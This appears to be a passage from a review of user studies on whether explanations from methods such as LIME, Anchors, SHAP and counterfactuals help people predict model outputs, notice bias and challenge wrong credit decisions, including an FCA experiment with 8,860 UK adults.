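Two years later, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made participants answer every question. They also chose cases so that the model was right in half of them, which meant that knowing who tends to earn a lot would not help participants predict the model's answers. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 answers.

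On census data, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 71% of the time before they saw any explanations. LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 20. Anchors raised it by 5 points, but the interval ran from −4 to 14, so the true effect could be zero. On film reviews, neither method made a clear difference, with gains of 1 point for LIME and 2 for Anchors.

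LIME was the only one of the five methods with a clear benefit on tabular data. This doesn't show it was better than Anchors, because the gap between them was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12. On average, only about four people tested each combination of method and dataset.

The participants also received more information from LIME than an applicant would. Hase and Bansal showed them the feature weights, the intercept, the total and the predicted output. LIME's usual list omits the intercept, which a reader needed to tell models A and B apart.

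An anchor covers only cases that meet its conditions, so it could not help with some of the edited film reviews. For example, the anchor for a review that began "A bittersweet film" was the word "bittersweet", which the edited version replaced with "teary".

### Better understanding, less trust

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a loan model less when they understood it better. The model discriminated against women, recommending loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women in a test set.

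For their main comparison, they recruited 438 people online, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw seven loan scenarios with one of six displays. In one scenario, a man and a woman had the same age, education, occupation and working hours, but the model treated them differently. The scores in this table are totals over the scenarios:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
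|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Ceteris-paribus profiles are graphs of how the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay the same. They had the highest trust score and almost the lowest comprehension score. Across all participants, comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (−0.28). The statistical analysis suggests that this was because people who understood the model better were more likely to notice the discrimination, and those who noticed it trusted the model less.

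Three follow-up experiments tested whether these links were causal. Their effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

- Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with a fairer one, explained in the same style, raised trust by 0.44.
- Making the display more complex while keeping the biased model raised trust by 0.20 and lowered perceived bias by 0.27. Comprehension hardly changed.

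People should trust a model less if it refuses women loans because they are women. A lender that chose its explanations by how much trust they produced would therefore choose badly here, and the last of these experiments suggests that it could win trust for a discriminatory model by changing the display. Whether participants agreed with how they thought the model would treat them affected trust by 1.26 standard deviations, far more than any change to the display did. Those who agreed included people who expected a loan and people who expected a refusal but thought it would be correct.

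The comparison is weaker evidence about LIME and Anchors as methods. Kaufman and colleagues gave all the displays the same feature order and contribution values, taken from SHAP, so LIME's high score comes from its bar chart rather than from values LIME computed. Two of the three comprehension questions asked which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or refusal. A list of weights answers both directly, but an anchor is not meant to answer either. Anchors might have done better on questions about whether the decision would stay the same if other parts of the application changed.

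The bias was also fairly easy to notice, because sex was one of only five features. If the model had discriminated through postcodes, participants would have had to suspect that postcode stood in for something else.

### Easy explanations and overconfidence

People can misread an explanation even when they find it easy. Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree, their tree-based version of LIME, in a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw explanations of an image containing three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and had to say how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence that another was there.

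The eight participants gave 25% more correct answers with the tree than with LIME, yet all of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach conclude that people were overconfident about LIME. This is plausible, but the study recorded how easy people found the explanations, and someone can find a chart easy to read and still doubt the answer she gets from it. Eight people are also too few to show how common such overconfidence is.

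In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues gave 46 people with technical training either LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that sorted homes into three price classes. At first, the two groups did about equally well at comprehension and at predicting the model's output. Both groups improved after they also saw explanations of cases the model had got wrong and of counterfactual cases, and the LIME group then predicted the model's output better than the SHAP group.

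People who felt confident tended to score well in the SHAP group but not in the LIME group, where the most confident participants had a median comprehension score of 10 and those with average confidence had 14. Some of the confusion came from the ranges LIME sorts feature values into. For two homes in the same price class, one explanation might list a feature as below 0.26 and another might list it as between 0.26 and 0.36, with no reason given for the difference.

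With SHAP, users' comprehension scores fell from 8.2 for a home that the model classified confidently to 5.5 for one near the boundary between classes. If this pattern is general, applicants whom the lender only just refused will get the explanations that are hardest to understand. But the researchers compared only one home of each type, so another difference between the homes may have caused the drop.

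Hase and Bansal also asked their participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7. They found no evidence that people did better with explanations they rated more highly. For census data, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

### Catching wrong credit decisions

The experiment closest to the applicant's situation is also by far the largest. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran it for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly gave each of them one of four types of explanation:

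- Plain list: all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. It did not describe how the algorithm used the data.
- Feature importance: only the features the algorithm considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- Combined: the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction as well as the sources and averages.
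- Combined with rule: the same information, plus the exact thresholds and conditions that the algorithm applied.

Every participant saw the same five applicants, one at a time, with each applicant's profile, the decision and the explanation. They had to imagine being that applicant and either accept the decision or challenge it. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes, and paid them for each correct answer.

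Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrong. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm had used incorrect data, since the explanation mentioned a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, the algorithm relied only on debt collection accounts in the past 24 months and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and use of only 11% of their available credit. In the third, it did not consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

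The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly:

| Decision | Plain list | Feature importance | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
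| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People judged best overall with the plain list, although it was the only explanation that did not describe how the algorithm worked. Feature importance lowered accuracy by 3 points, and the combined explanation that included the rule lowered it by 7.

People who saw the plain list challenged 73% of the wrong decisions on average, compared with 68% for those who saw feature importance, 67% with the combined explanation and 61% with the rule. All four groups accepted the two correct decisions about 95% of the time, so the plain-list group did not do better by objecting to everything.

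The best evidence about rules comes from comparing the last two groups, because their explanations differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule reduced the share of people who challenged the refusal based on one feature from 71% to 59%. It also reduced detection of the ignored features from 36% to 31% and of the incorrect data from 95% to 93%.

Participants' opinions showed the opposite pattern. With the plain list, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. In the plain-list group, 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 78% of those who saw the rule. People who saw feature importance were also better at naming the most important feature (83% to 85%, against 67%). They had understood that part of the explanation, but it did not help them notice that the algorithm was relying on the feature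 too heavily.

### Two possible reasons for the FCA results

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons why more information about the algorithm helped with one error and hurt with the others. The first, which they call the salience of errors, is that an incorrect entry is easier to spot in a short list. The explanations that showed only the features the algorithm had considered were shorter than the plain list, which would explain why people who saw them were slightly better at spotting the false collection account. For a model that uses many features, these explanations could be longer than the plain list, and the advantage might disappear or reverse.

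The second hypothesis is that information about the algorithm's logic is confirmatory, meaning that it encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its logic when they should be asking whether the logic is sensible. Suppose the rule is to refuse anyone with a recent collection account. A participant sees that the applicant has one, concludes that the algorithm worked properly and accepts the refusal. The plain list gives her no rule to check, so she has to ask whether someone who earns £180,000 is likely to repay.

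The rule's large effect on this case fits the second hypothesis well, and so does the higher confidence of people who knew more about the algorithm. But the experiment was not designed to show how people reached their answers. Part of the plain list's advantage may simply come from covering all the data, which put the £280,000 income next to the average for past applicants. The other explanations showed only what the algorithm had considered, so they probably omitted the income, and participants had to notice it in the profile. This can't explain the effect of adding the rule, since the groups with and without it saw the same features.

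The experiment tested the form of the explanations, not LIME's errors. The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit files, so they could describe exactly which features it used. A lender that used LIME on a complex model might also name the wrong features, and the FCA results don't show how often people would notice.

The rule was also the algorithm's own, not a legal standard such as a requirement that income cover expenses and the new instalment. People might use such a standard to find mistakes, or they might defer to it as they did to the rule. We can't tell which from the experiment, because no group received a legal justification.

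Several other limits affect how far the results apply to real refusals. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so we don't know whether the plain list was better than no explanation. All the explanations were tables, and a chart or a letter might work differently. The three wrong decisions were all refusals, and two involved people with very high incomes, whose cases are unusually easy to judge by common sense. The researchers judged decisions right or wrong by their own predictions of who would miss a payment, and a real lender might have other grounds for refusing.

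### What people like to read

The gap between confidence and accuracy in the FCA experiment is a reason for caution about studies that only ask for opinions. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of a neural network trained on the German Credit data. They compared three forms:

- Plain reasons: "Because X, the prediction is P", where X is one, two or three features that LIME ranked highest.
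- Counterfactuals: a change that would have led to a different prediction.
- Complex counterfactuals: a longer "even if" statement about changes that would have left the prediction the same.

The plain reasons have no numbers, so they resemble a US refusal letter more closely than LIME's usual chart does. About 70% of participants found them understandable, compared with 75% for ordinary counterfactuals and 70% for complex ones. The plain reasons and the ordinary counterfactuals each gave enough detail for about 40% of participants, and the complex counterfactuals did for just over half.

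Participants were also more satisfied with the level of detail when explanations named more features. Across all three forms, about 35% were satisfied when the explanation named one feature, 50% when it named two and 60% when it named three. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people value explanations of medium complexity most, which is useful for a lender deciding how long its letters should be. But the participants never had to predict the model's output or find a mistake, so the explanations they liked could still have misled them.

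Another study on loans also found a preference for more detail. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) showed participants pairs of statements about hypothetical applicants. One was short, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", and the other added a reason, such as a fair credit score. In scenarios where the lender had refused the loan, participants preferred the longer version by 80% to 20%. The study did not measure whether the added reason improved anyone's decisions.

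*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared understanding across four groups, which got no explanation, feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals with a range of values. In our example, a counterfactual with a range might be "With an income of $31,000 to $36,000 you would have got the loan." Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it, compared with no explanation. The study did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary counterfactuals help.

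### Why the studies disagree

Small samples explain some of the conflict between the 2018 and 2020 results, and the different treatment of "I don't know" answers explains more. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests that if-then rules work well because people are used to reasoning that if the conditions hold, the conclusion follows. That fits the success of anchors in 2018, but it doesn't explain why they had no clear benefit in Hase and Bansal's test.

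A larger experiment suggests that which kind of explanation works better depends on the model and the task. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the decisions of one of two neural networks, which judged either the quality of wines or whether mushrooms were edible. Some participants got a decision tree, some a set of weights, and some a mixture of the two. Unlike LIME or Anchors, these explanations described the whole model. Each participant made 40 predictions, with the explanation on screen for some and hidden for others. In another 40 trials, they had to change one feature to reverse the model's decision.

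Participants correctly predicted the mushroom model's output 79% of the time and the wine model's 75% of the time when they could see the rules, but only 64% of the time for either model when the rules were hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For the wine model, people who had learned the weights predicted better from memory than people who had learned the rules (72% against 64%).

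People also did better with weights when they had to reverse the wine model's decision, succeeding in 44% of trials with weights and 27% with rules. For the mushroom model, weights and rules did not differ significantly on this task, but rules were much better for prediction when the explanation was on screen (79% with rules, 66% with weights). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the wine data are closer to linear, which suits weights. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, which may have made its rules easier to follow.

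Memory may also help explain Hase and Bansal's results. In one of their tests, participants could not look back at the explanations while they made predictions, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points with LIME but only 0.9 with Anchors. In the other, the explanation stayed visible, and accuracy rose by 5.3 points with LIME and 5.7 with Anchors. None of these four changes was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence. An applicant can keep her letter, so the results from the second test are more relevant to her.

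People's background knowledge also matters. In a trial run by Jalali and colleagues, people relied on what they already believed about crime and house prices, so the researchers replaced feature names such as "crime rate" with codes. This made the study a better test of the explanations themselves. But people in the FCA experiment needed background knowledge to see that a very high income should have counted.

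The type of fault can explain why attributions exposed a problem in some studies and not in others. In the husky experiment and the study of biased loans, the explanation included a suspicious feature, which was snow in the first and the applicant's sex in the second. In the FCA experiment, the algorithm used sensible features but wrongly ignored others, so readers had to notice for themselves what was missing from the explanation.

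The studies also set different goals, since people need to follow a model's logic to predict its decisions but question that logic to judge them. A rule can therefore help people predict decisions but make them worse at spotting errors. For example, someone who learns that the algorithm refuses everyone with a recent collection account can correctly predict the FCA's fourth decision, but may also accept that decision because it fits the rule.

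Most of the participants could probably use the explanations better than ordinary applicants can. The early studies tested students with relevant training. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people, almost as many as they kept, for failing simple questions about the display and the explanations. A lender must send its letter to everyone it refuses, including people who would fail such questions.
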